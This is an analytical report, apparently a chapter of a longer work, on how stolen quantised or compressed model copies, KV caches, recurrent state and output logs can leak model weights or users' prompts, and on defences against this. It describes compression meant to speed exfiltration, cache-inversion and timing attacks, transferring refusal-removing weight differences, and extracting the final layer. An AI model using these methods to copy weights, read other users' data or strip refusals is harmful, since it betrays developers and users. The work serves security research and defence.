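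A no-refusal version may also remain useful to a thief after the developer replaces the model. *Watch the Weights* cites earlier work in which researchers took the weight changes from one model's instruction training and added them to another model with the same architecture. If refusals behave similarly, someone with both the ordinary and no-refusal versions of a model could subtract one from the other and try adding the difference to the model's successor. The paper doesn't test this on refusals, but the possibility is a reason to keep guarding a no-refusal version after the original model is retired. If the developer trained that version as an adapter, the file to guard might be only 105 MB.

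## Quantised and compressed copies

Unlike a no-refusal version, a quantised copy gives a thief the same model in a smaller file. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes quantisation as the default way to serve large language models at scale, so the copies on a developer's servers may well be quantised.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

In a common 4-bit format, each weight w becomes a whole number q between −7 and 7, and a group of neighbouring weights shares one scale s:

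s = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 7

q = w ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number

ŵ = s × q

The file stores q and s, and the model calculates with ŵ in place of w. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, note that setting the scale from the largest value works surprisingly well despite its simplicity. For a group of four weights whose largest is 0.070 in size, the scale is 0.010:

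| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Value the model uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.021 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.020 |
| −0.070 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.070 |
| 0.034 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.030 |
| 0.006 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.010 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, which is 0.005 here. If the second weight were −0.70, the scale would be 0.10 and the other three weights would round to zero. Smaller groups limit the damage from such outliers but need more scales.

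With one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, the average is 4 + 16 ÷ 128 = 4.125 bits per parameter, and the running example takes about 51.6 GB. The 50 GB given earlier left out the scales. With groups of 32 weights, it would take 56.3 GB. A thief could copy 51.6 GB in about 14 hours at one megabyte a second, compared with 2.3 days for the 16-bit weights, and could run the model on one 80 GB chip instead of three.

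In practice, model files often mix precisions. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which pass each token through only a few of many blocks called experts. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly released model of this kind, stores most of its experts in 4 bits but keeps its attention matrices and several other parts in 16 bits.

### How close the copies come to the original

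Quantising a model to 8 bits usually reduces its performance very little. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death* (2024) found that an 8-bit floating-point format was essentially lossless, while 8-bit integers reduced performance by 1% to 3% per task and 4-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit integers. The study covered Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and ran more than 500,000 evaluations, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026).

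More recent 4-bit tests show larger losses in some smaller models. The first four rows below are from Xin and colleagues and use AIME, an American mathematics contest. The last row is from *QATFactory* (2026).

| Model | Test | Original | 4-bit copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | AIME 2024 | 80.0% (8-bit original) | 80.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Ultra (253 billion) | AIME 2024 | 75.0% | 76.0% |
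| Llama Nemotron Super (49 billion) | AIME 2025 | 46.0% | 32.3% |
| AceReason Nemotron (7 billion) | AIME 2024 | 73.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after further training | Average of five mathematics tests | 52.1% | 48.1% |

The 49-billion-parameter model lost less than 5 points on each of the three other tests, so its contest result is an extreme case. The running example has 100 billion parameters, which puts it between the sizes of the models that lost nothing and those that lost several points.

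The conversion method can affect accuracy more than the number of bits. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. A related model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits.

Standard scores can also miss damage from quantisation. Jang and colleagues tested models as customer-service agents that look up and change records by calling software tools. When Gemma-4-31B was quantised to 4 bits, its score on the telecom test fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the agent had plenty of chances to recover. When the researchers counted only conversations with at most two failed calls, the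 gap in success between the original and the 4-bit copy grew to 16.7 points.

The 4-bit copies made significantly more errors than the originals in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and in one of those two, errors stayed rare. Almost all of the copies' mistakes were ones that the originals also made. A thief would therefore get an agent that makes mostly the same mistakes as the original, sometimes more often. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit copies lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

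When a model is quantised below 4 bits, its performance drops first on long tasks. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, cites a 3-bit copy of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on AIME, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many tasks as the original on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software projects that take an agent an average of about 150 tool calls each.

Kim's own copies did better. The original solved 44 of the 113 tasks, and the copies solved 47 at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 and 33 at 2. The differences between the original and the two larger copies could be due to chance. The method concentrates on the words the model writes, rather than the long files and tool outputs it reads, and adjusts the copy until its predictions for those words match the original's. Anyone making such a copy therefore needs the original. The results cover one model and come from the method's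 developer, but if they hold for larger models, a 31 GB copy of the running example could do nearly everything the 200 GB file can.

For some models, the 4-bit file is the finished product rather than a reduced copy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes quantisation-aware training, in which the model calculates with rounded weights during training so that it learns to work with them. The developers applied this to the experts, which hold much of the model, and the finished model runs on those 4-bit weights. Higher-precision master weights exist for training, but a thief who takes the 4-bit file gets the same model that customers use. If a developer protected quantised copies of such a model less strictly than 16-bit ones, the finished model would have the weaker protection.

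### Training a quantised copy and restoring its quality

A thief can turn a 4-bit copy back into a 16-bit file by multiplying each stored number by its scale. The file grows to its old size, but the discarded digits are still lost. In the four-weight example, every original value between 0.025 and 0.035 becomes 0.030, and the original can't be recovered from the file.

The thief can still train the converted model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format, and NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) describes converting the 20-billion-parameter version to 16 bits and fine-tuning it. The model's pass rate rose from 16% to 99% on a test of reasoning in other languages, and from 30% to 98% on a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Rounding the tuned model back to 4 bits reduced the second pass rate to 59%, but quantisation-aware training kept it at 97%.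 OpenAI had prepared this model for 4 bits, so a copy that someone rounded after training might respond less well to fine-tuning. The result shows that low precision alone doesn't prevent someone from changing a model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses.

Restoring the quality lost in quantisation is harder without the original model. Xin and colleagues retrained 4-bit copies in two ways, using either ordinary training examples or distillation, in which the copy learns to match the probability the original gives to every possible next token. The table shows the copies' scores on AIME 2025.

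| Model | Original | 4-bit copy | Retrained on examples | Retrained with the original as teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Nemotron Super (49 billion) | 46.0% | 32.3% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9 billion) | 71.1% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 71.5% |
| AceReason Nemotron (7 billion) | 63.5% | 58.7% | 46.1% | 62.0% |

Distillation restored almost all of the lost performance, using about 0.3 billion tokens for the 49-billion-parameter model. The choice of text mattered surprisingly little. AceReason recovered its mathematical ability even when the researchers trained it only on code.

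Retraining AceReason on ordinary examples made it much worse than the 4-bit copy that had not been retrained. The examples came from an earlier stage of training, but AceReason had learned many of its skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces successful attempts. The researchers conclude that retraining on such examples can break the skills that reinforcement learning added.

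The best method for repairing a quantised copy requires the original model, and a thief who has the original doesn't need to repair the copy. For a recent reasoning model, a thief with only the 4-bit copy may do better to use it as it is.

Quantisation may also weaken some of the developer's changes to the model. Ma's *Towards Quantization-Adversarial Reparameterizations* lists the undoing of unlearning and the failure of safeguards among the risks of quantisation. Rounding can erase a small change. For example, if a developer reduced a weight from 0.034 to 0.031 to suppress some knowledge, both values would round to 0.030. Exact unlearning avoids this problem.

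### The miqu leak

One of the two leaks RAND counted involved a quantised copy. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it from the message board 4chan. VentureBeat reported that people who tried the model found it approached GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had openly released, in most early community tests.

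Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. He said Mistral had retrained the old model from Meta's openly released Llama 2 and distributed it "quite openly". He left the post online and suggested that the poster "might consider attribution".

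Nobody had to break into Mistral for the leak to happen, because the customer already had a copy. Rounding the weights did little to reduce interest in the file. An "unquantized version" was circulating within days, and one researcher expected fine-tuned versions to follow. If that version was made only from the quantised files, it could not have restored the digits lost in rounding, but people could train it with ordinary tools.

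Mistral's loss was probably modest because the model was old. A leak of a customer's quantised copy of a current flagship model would be much more serious, and it could happen in the same way.

### Compressing a model only to move it

A provider's quantised copies have to run efficiently while compressed, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief's copy does not. A provider incurs the overhead of a compressed format with every request, whereas a thief can decompress the model once, train it to repair the damage, and then run it normally. The thief can therefore accept far heavier compression than any provider would. Brown and Mazeika made the same argument in an earlier workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*

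The study's method replaces each group of weights with the closest match from a shared list of patterns. The file stores one list position per group, so it can average less than one bit per weight. The researchers trained the decompressed models on general text and then on example conversations.

The tests used two openly released models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model received 1 billion tokens of repair training, which the paper puts at about 0.01% of its pre-training data, and the larger model received 50 million tokens. The comparison method, AQLM, is a leading form of quantisation for models that must run while compressed. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%.

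| Model | Bits per parameter | Compressed and repaired | AQLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5%) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5%) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.52 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. To check whether the repair training had taught it the answers again, the researchers gave the same training to networks with random weights. These scored 25.6% and 27.4%, roughly what guessing would give, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

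At 1.15 bits per parameter, the model in the running example would shrink to 14.4 GB, which a thief could copy in four hours at one megabyte a second. On the same assumptions as the earlier training estimates, repair training on a billion tokens would take 100 chips about four hours, a small expense for a state or a large company.

### Limits of the compression results

The 1.15-bit result is about 14-fold compression (16 ÷ 1.15), and the model got worse in ways that the exam barely shows, although the paper describes the result as 16-fold compression without reduced performance. The model's loss on general web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. Training on conversations can't explain most of the increase, since the 2.03-bit copy had the same training and its loss rose only to 3.33.

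The larger model held up less well. At 1.52 bits it scored 14.5 points higher than AQLM but 22 points lower than the original, and it kept only about half of the original's advantage over guessing. It also received a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment can't show whether bigger models are harder to compress this way or simply need more repair.

The abstract's upper figure of 100-fold compression and a claim of 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B have much weaker support. The 160-fold figure corresponds to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would reduce the running example to 1.25 GB. The estimate is based on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. The researchers lacked the resources to run full evaluations on Llama 3 models.

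A small difference in weights doesn't guarantee a working model. If every weight in a model were either 0.01 or −0.01, replacing them all with zero would give an average squared error of just 0.0001 but destroy the model. The best performance result below one bit is 48.4%, at 0.58 bits.

The method might also work better on large models. Xin and colleagues found that very large models tolerated 4-bit rounding best, and Brown and colleagues found that weight error tended to fall as models grew. However, an exam of short questions is an easy test for a compressed model. Kim's 2-bit copy did noticeably worse than its original on long software tasks, and the AceReason result suggests that repair on general text could damage skills learned through reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet shown that a recent reasoning model survives compression to around one bit and subsequent repair.

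The paper also estimates how compression changes a thief's chance of success:

transfer time in days = compressed size ÷ amount transferred per day

chance of success = (1 − p)^(transfer time)

Here p is the chance that the defender notices on any one day. The paper's formula multiplies the model's size by a "compression ratio", which makes sense only if the ratio is the fraction of the original size that remains, such as 1/32.

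The paper's example model has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 TB at 16 bits each. Copying it at one megabyte a second would take 42 days, or 1.3 days with 32-fold compression. If the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1%, as assumed in the paper, the thief would succeed 96% of the time without compression and 99.9% with it. If p were 5%, the chances would be 12% and 94%. Compression therefore helps a thief most when the defender is fairly good at noticing or the transfer is very slow. However, 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per parameter, and at that level the smaller Qwen2 model had already lost at least 8 points.

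The estimate leaves out the work of compressing the model on the victim's machines, which a defender might notice. A thief who finds a quantised copy in storage can skip that work, so an existing 51.6 GB file may be more useful than a 14.4 GB one the thief would still have to make.

### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences. One trains the model to resist compression by penalising correlations between the rows of its matrices, because repeated patterns are easier to compress. After 100 million tokens of this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3% to 10% harder to compress. In the running example, a 14.4 GB file would grow to at most 16 GB.

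A second defence changes the stored weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. In attention, the model effectively multiplies two matrices, so the developer can transform one and apply the opposite transformation to the other without changing the product, just as doubling 3 and halving 4 still gives 12 when they are multiplied. Pieces of the model copied at different times no longer fit together. However, the researchers found that a standard matrix calculation largely cancels the changes. They got one layer working again with a few dozen training steps, although relearning all the layers at once was much harder. They concluded that this defence is not enough on its own.

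They preferred a watermark that makes small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer to hide a 128-bit message about when and where the weights were stored. If every server has its own message, a leaked copy can be traced to the server it came from. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one chip. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

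The researchers did not test whether someone could remove the watermark deliberately. The fine-tuning also used far fewer tokens than the 50 million to 1 billion they used to repair compressed models, so the result doesn't show that the watermark would survive the kind of theft the paper describes.

Ma proposes rearranging the weights so that the model works normally at high precision but fails when someone applies standard quantisation. This could stop people from casually making small copies of a leaked file. The method would be inconvenient for a developer that wants to serve quantised copies itself, and it is not designed to stop a thief who is prepared to retrain the model.

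### Pruned, distilled and draft models

Developers can also shrink a model by pruning it, which means removing parts of it. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) removed half of the experts from a model with 35 billion parameters and stored the rest in 4 bits. Together, these steps reduced the file from 70 GB at 16 bits to about 10.5 GB, and pruning left accuracy unchanged on the tasks tested. A pruned copy can be nearly as useful as the full model for such tasks, but a thief can't rebuild the missing experts from it.

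A distilled student loses more, because it has to fit the teacher's behaviour into a different and usually much smaller set of weights. It tends to keep the teacher's style and its skill at the kinds of task it was trained on, but is likely to lose rare facts and ability on unfamiliar problems. Brown and colleagues note that students trained only on a model's answers typically perform much worse than the teacher. A developer can train better students from its own model because it can use the teacher's full output probabilities.

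Imitating a different model is harder than repairing a copy of the same one. When Xin and colleagues restored the 4-bit Nemotron Nano V2, it scored 71.5% on AIME 2025 with its own 9-billion-parameter original as the teacher, and 69.8% with a 12-billion-parameter relative. They suggest that adapting to another model's behaviour takes more training data.

In the running example, a student with 10 billion parameters would take up 20 GB at 16 bits, more than the whole model at 1.15 bits. A thief with plenty of computing power should therefore prefer the compressed model, if it can be repaired. The student suits a thief who has one chip and doesn't want to train anything, because it works immediately. The student would take up 5.2 GB if quantised to 4 bits.

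Draft models keep even less, because the large model corrects their guesses wherever the text is hard to predict. On its own, a draft model is at best a weak language model. Anyone with the large model can train a new draft model for it, as NVIDIA did for gpt-oss, so stealing the draft model as well saves a thief little effort.

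## Inference caches and stored outputs

Unlike a quantised copy, which contains the model itself, a KV cache mainly contains a numerical form of the text that the model has read and written. A server creates the cache while answering a request and may keep it afterwards.

### What a KV cache stores

In each attention head, the model multiplies a new token's vector x by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of those tokens a share of the attention:

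share of token j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all tokens up to i)

Here i is the new token, qᵢ · kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and d is the number of entries in each vector, 128 in the running example. The shares add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values weighted by these shares. If three tokens have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 0.7v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃.

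A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The model needs each token's query only once, so the server discards the query and caches the key and value. Without this cache, the server would have to recalculate the keys and values of the whole text for every token it writes.

In the running example, each token has one key and one value in each of 8 key-value heads and 80 layers, and every number takes two bytes:

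2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB per token

A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs a 33 GB cache, although its text takes up only about half a megabyte. Three 80 GB chips have 40 GB left after loading the weights, so they could hold only one such conversation at a time. Providers move caches to other storage because of this memory shortage.

### Where providers keep caches, and for how long

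Requests often begin with the same text as earlier ones. Each new message in a conversation is sent with all the previous ones, and many requests to a service start with the same instructions from its operator. With prefix caching, the server reuses the stored keys and values for the shared beginning and calculates only the rest.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes caches spread across the AI chip's memory, the server's ordinary memory and solid-state drives. It lists cache lifetimes of 5 minutes for Anthropic, 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI, one hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, let the operator choose the lifetime. Providers can change these settings, so the figures may be out of date.

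Operators have a reason to keep larger caches, because they can reuse more stored tokens. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) kept the caches of a model with more than 100 billion parameters on a solid-state drive. In a test where a fifth of the requests began identically, ordinary prefix caching found 3.3% of tokens in a 30 GB cache and 17.9% in a 1 TB cache. In the running example, 1 TB would hold the keys and values of about 3 million tokens.

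Caches also move between machines when a service uses one machine to process the prompt and another to generate the answer. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that providers almost always store and transmit caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow down responses. Some services run the model in protected hardware that hides users' data from the cloud provider, but even these may move the cache outside that protection to save time.

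### Reading a stolen cache

A thief who reads a cache gets the conversation, including the user's prompts, the model's answers, the operator's private instructions and any documents the service added to the prompt, but not the model itself. The user's own words may be a small part of this text. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that user text made up only 8.8% of the prompts in a public collection of search questions and retrieved passages.

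Luo and colleagues tested three ways of recovering the input text from a stolen cache. In an inversion attack, the attacker treats each stored key or value as the result of a known multiplication and solves for the input. In a collision attack, they guess the next token, calculate the keys it would produce, and compare those with the stolen keys. In an injection attack, they load the stolen cache into a copy of the model and prompt it to repeat the previous content.

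The researchers used 1,000 real chatbot conversations and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how closely the wording of the recovered text matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The inversion and collision results use only the first layer of the cache. For the collision attack, the attacker had also studied caches made from known text.

| Target model | Weights the attacker had | Inversion | Collision | Injection |
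| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | The target's own | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The target's own | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B | Its base model's | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B's | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Inversion failed on most of the newer models because their keys are much shorter than the input vectors. In the running example, a token's keys in one layer contain 1,024 numbers and the input vector contains 10,240, so many input vectors would give the same keys. Guessing still works because the vocabulary is finite and different tokens almost always produce different keys.

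All three methods require the weights of the model or a close relative, so stealing the weights makes stolen caches readable. A thief could copy caches now and read them if the weights leak later. The result for the fine-tuned model in the table shows that the base model's weights may be enough to read a fine-tuned model's caches, although recovery from the middle layer scored only 0.12. Caches from an openly released model lack this protection because the weights are already public.

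The cache's large size doesn't protect it much either. The collision attack needs only one layer, which is 4 KB per token in the running example. At one megabyte a second, the full cache of a 10,000-token conversation would take 55 minutes to copy, but one layer would take 41 seconds. Recovering the text from one layer took an average of two to five seconds on a 1-billion-parameter model, but a 100-billion-parameter model would need more computation for each guess.

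### Encrypting or scrambling the cache

Encrypting the cache is the obvious defence. In Luo and colleagues' test, encryption with AES, a standard cipher, took 3.0 seconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as the 3.4 seconds the model needed to create each gigabyte. At that rate, encrypting the 33 GB cache in the running example would add about 99 seconds. The test used simple code that wasn't optimised for AI chips, so a provider could probably encrypt faster.

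The researchers propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache in a way the server can reverse. It handles the keys in blocks of at least 16 tokens, and the values in the same way:

K′ = SP(K + A)M

KV-Cloak adds a secret table of numbers, A, to the keys of one block, K. P is a random reordering that changes with every block, and S and M are secret matrices. The server doesn't have to restore the original order, because each key already reflects its token's position and a weighted average is the same in any order. The developer can save time by building the multiplication by M into the model's weights in advance.

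KV-Cloak took 0.015 seconds per gigabyte, or about half a second for the 33 GB cache, and reduced all three attacks to the level of chance. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed at 66.8%. Adding random noise to the cache instead cut accuracy to 28.3% and still let the collision attack recover text from several models. KV-Cloak doesn't yet work with quantised caches, and the server has to keep the secret matrices in protected hardware.

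The paper's claim that nobody could find those secrets by brute force seems doubtful for the smallest blocks. It estimates the number of steps as (b²d + bd²) × b!, where b is the number of tokens in a block and d is the number of values in each key. With 16 tokens and keys of 128 numbers, this gives 6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which a chip performing 400 trillion steps a second would finish in about four hours. The formula is only a rough guide, and a real search would run more slowly, but the safety margin is far smaller than with standard encryption. Blocks of 32 tokens would require about 10⁴¹ steps, too many to be feasible.

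### What response times reveal

Someone can learn about a cache's contents without copying it or having any weights. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how this can happen when many customers share a server. The server finds stored blocks by a hash of their text and the text before them, but the hash doesn't depend on who sent the request. If a stranger's prompt begins with the same text as a customer's, the server reuses the customer's cache and starts answering sooner. The stranger can infer from the quick response that someone recently sent that text.

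In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of signal in an attack called PromptPeek, which reconstructs another customer's prompt token by token. The attack can also use the order in which the server handles requests. According to Chu and colleagues' summary, PromptPeek recovered users' inputs in 99% of cases, the templates around them in 98% and whole prompts in 95%. It needed 148 to 306 requests per token, so a 200-token prompt would take roughly 30,000 to 61,000 requests, which a provider could notice.

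Luo and colleagues doubt that timing attacks are practical against systems such as vLLM, which by default reuse cached text in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker would have to guess all 16 correctly to see any difference in timing, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. This is a good argument against reconstructing unknown text, but it is weaker when the attacker already knows most of the text. In a standard form where only a name or diagnosis varies, for example, there may be only a few plausible blocks to test.

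Commercial services have had this weakness. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 using their own accounts and prompts made of random letters. They compared response times for new prompts with those for prompts whose beginning another account had already sent. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one model's cache among all customers. OpenAI shared the cache of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models in the audit shared caches only within an organisation. The researchers told the providers, and at least five made changes.

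A server can reuse its cached vectors for the beginning of a prompt with a different ending only if those vectors don't depend on later text. The audit detected this kind of reuse in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so the researchers concluded that it was a decoder-only model, the same general type as a chatbot, which OpenAI had not made public.

### The cost of separate caches

A provider can stop these timing leaks between customers by giving each customer a separate cache. The server then has to calculate and store cache entries for the same text again for every customer who sends it. Chu and colleagues found that this increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for the larger Llama-2-70B.

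The effect of giving each user a separate cache depends on how customers use the service. In one collection of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, 63% of the cache could be reused between users and none within a single user's requests. In a collection of longer conversations, the figures were 9% between users and 31% within one user's requests. Separate caches would remove most of the benefit of reuse in the first collection but preserve much of it in the second.

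Delaying cached responses to hide the timing difference is a poor alternative. An attacker can repeat a test many times and average the results, so the delay has to be nearly as long as recomputing the text would take, which removes the benefit of caching.

Chu and colleagues propose SafeKV, which shares only the parts of a cache that seem harmless. It treats each new block as private until automatic checks find no sensitive information, and makes a shared block private again if the pattern of requests looks suspicious. SafeKV reduced the extra delay from separate caches by up to 41%.

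CachePrune makes the same choice for individual tokens, so one account number doesn't prevent the server from sharing the rest of a passage. An automatic detector marked only 2.3% of users' text as sensitive. Sharing shortened the time to the first token by a factor of up to 4.5. An attacker trying to guess the hidden words from the surrounding text recovered 2.2% of them exactly and the meaning of 6.4%.

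Both systems depend on their detectors to recognise sensitive material. Names, telephone numbers and account numbers are fairly easy to recognise, but a company's plan to buy a competitor may contain nothing that looks like personal information. Separate caches are safer for customers who handle such material, and the measured delays suggest that many could accept the slower responses.

Separate caches don't stop a service's traffic from leaking information in other ways. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes research on chatbots that sent each token in its own encrypted packet. Each packet's length revealed the token's length, and a model trained on these lengths reconstructed 29% of responses and identified the topic of 55%.

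### Traces of earlier text

A cached passage can also reveal text that came before it. After the first layer, each token's vector includes information from earlier tokens, so its keys and values in later layers do too. Deleting a name's own entries from the cache may therefore leave traces of the name in the entries for later tokens.

Ikeda and colleagues noticed that a document's saved cache can reveal text that came before the document. They were developing a system that reuses the cache of a document after different introductions. They gave the model a prompt containing a person's surname followed by a document, and saved only the document's part of the cache. They then reused that part in a new prompt without the surname and asked the model for it. They tested 100 common American and Japanese surnames with three attempts each, and the model produced the right one at least once for 35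 of them. It produced none when the original prompt had not included a surname.

The test used only one model, and the original prompt asked it to remember the name, which probably encouraged leakage. The researchers still changed their system to create document caches with no user's text before the document. The result is also a reason to test CachePrune for similar leaks, because CachePrune can share text that originally followed a sensitive word. It looks for passages that depend little on their surroundings, which should reduce the risk.

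### Recurrent state

Some newer models replace part of the attention mechanism with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed number of values and updates them with each token, whereas an attention layer stores a key and value for every token. These fixed values, called the recurrent state, can contain information from the whole conversation. In Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, the recurrent state contains 4.7 million numbers, or about 9 MB at 16 bits each.

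Fu, Liu and colleagues tested how much a small part of the state reveals (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026). They created conversations in which an invented person mentioned a private condition and a secret word, each with four possible values. They trained a classifier on some of these people and tested it on others. The classifier used 8,192 numbers, or 0.17% of the state. In two runs, it identified the condition in 84% and 89% of cases and the secret word in 43% and 34%. Guessing would be correct in 25% of cases.

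The information faded during later conversation but didn't disappear. After 24 exchanges on public topics, the classifier identified the condition in 42% of cases, compared with 21% in matched conversations with a different condition. In another test, it estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from the state that their comments produced, with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

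Fu and colleagues also showed that someone with an ordinary account on a shared AI chip could learn a little from the chip's power use. The attack estimated the ages of 60 of the authors with an average error of 9.6 years, only slightly better than guessing the median. It required repeated requests and careful calibration.

These attacks choose among known possibilities or estimate a number, whereas the attacks on KV caches can recover whole texts. But the state is harder to clean up than a KV cache because it has no separate entry for each token. Fu and colleagues recommend giving the state the same access controls as the prompt and clearing or recalculating it between sessions. They also advise cloud providers to treat power readings as customer data.

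### Whether a cache can reveal weights

In principle, a cache contains some information about the weights. A key is the product of an input vector and a weight matrix, k = xW, apart from a known adjustment for the token's position. A thief who knew both x and k would have a linear equation for each number in k. The matrix that produces the keys in the running example has 10,240 rows, so 10,240 tokens with linearly independent input vectors would be enough to calculate the matrix.

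The cache doesn't contain x. In the first layer, x comes from a learned table with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. In later layers, it depends on all the weights in the layers before. A thief who knows the text but has no weights would therefore have to work out both x and the weights from their product, and many pairs would fit.

Even a thief who recovered all the key and value matrices would have only about 1.7 billion weights, or 1.7% of the model. The thief would do better against a private fine-tuned version of a public model. If fine-tuning hadn't changed the embedding table, the public copy could supply the first layer's inputs, and the thief could then work out the changes to that layer's key and value matrices. This wouldn't help with the adapter in the running example, which leaves those matrices unchanged.

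This is an argument from algebra, not an experimental result. Luo and colleagues tested an attacker who had the weights and recovered text, so their experiments don't show whether someone could use known text to recover weights. A cache does directly reveal some of the architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of the keys and values.

### Saved output probabilities

Developers may also keep logs of prompts and answers. These logs are much smaller than the caches for the same conversations, and a thief can read them without the model's weights. Protecting the cache does little for a customer's privacy if the conversation is also in an unencrypted log.

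Some developers save the model's scores for every possible next token along with its answers, for example to evaluate the model or train a student. The model converts these scores into probabilities. The last weight matrix W calculates the list of scores z from the model's final internal vector h:

z = Wh

If the running example has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, W contains about 1 billion weights and takes up 2 GB. Each list has 100,000 scores, but they all come from the 10,240 numbers in h. Once someone has 10,240 independent lists, every further list is a combination of those. The number of lists collected before new ones stop adding information therefore gives the model's width.

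The lists also reveal W, up to an unknown 10,240 by 10,240 matrix. This matrix remains unknown because an opposite change to h can cancel a change to W, leaving every score the same.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The API didn't return complete lists of token scores, but it showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers adjust the scores, which was enough to work out the rest.

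| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The recovered matrices for ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from the uncertainty that the attack could not remove. The researchers did not attempt to recover the gpt-3.5-turbo matrices and deleted the data from their attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

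Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer, because the calculations in the rest of the model are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, which would be about 1% of the weights in the running example.

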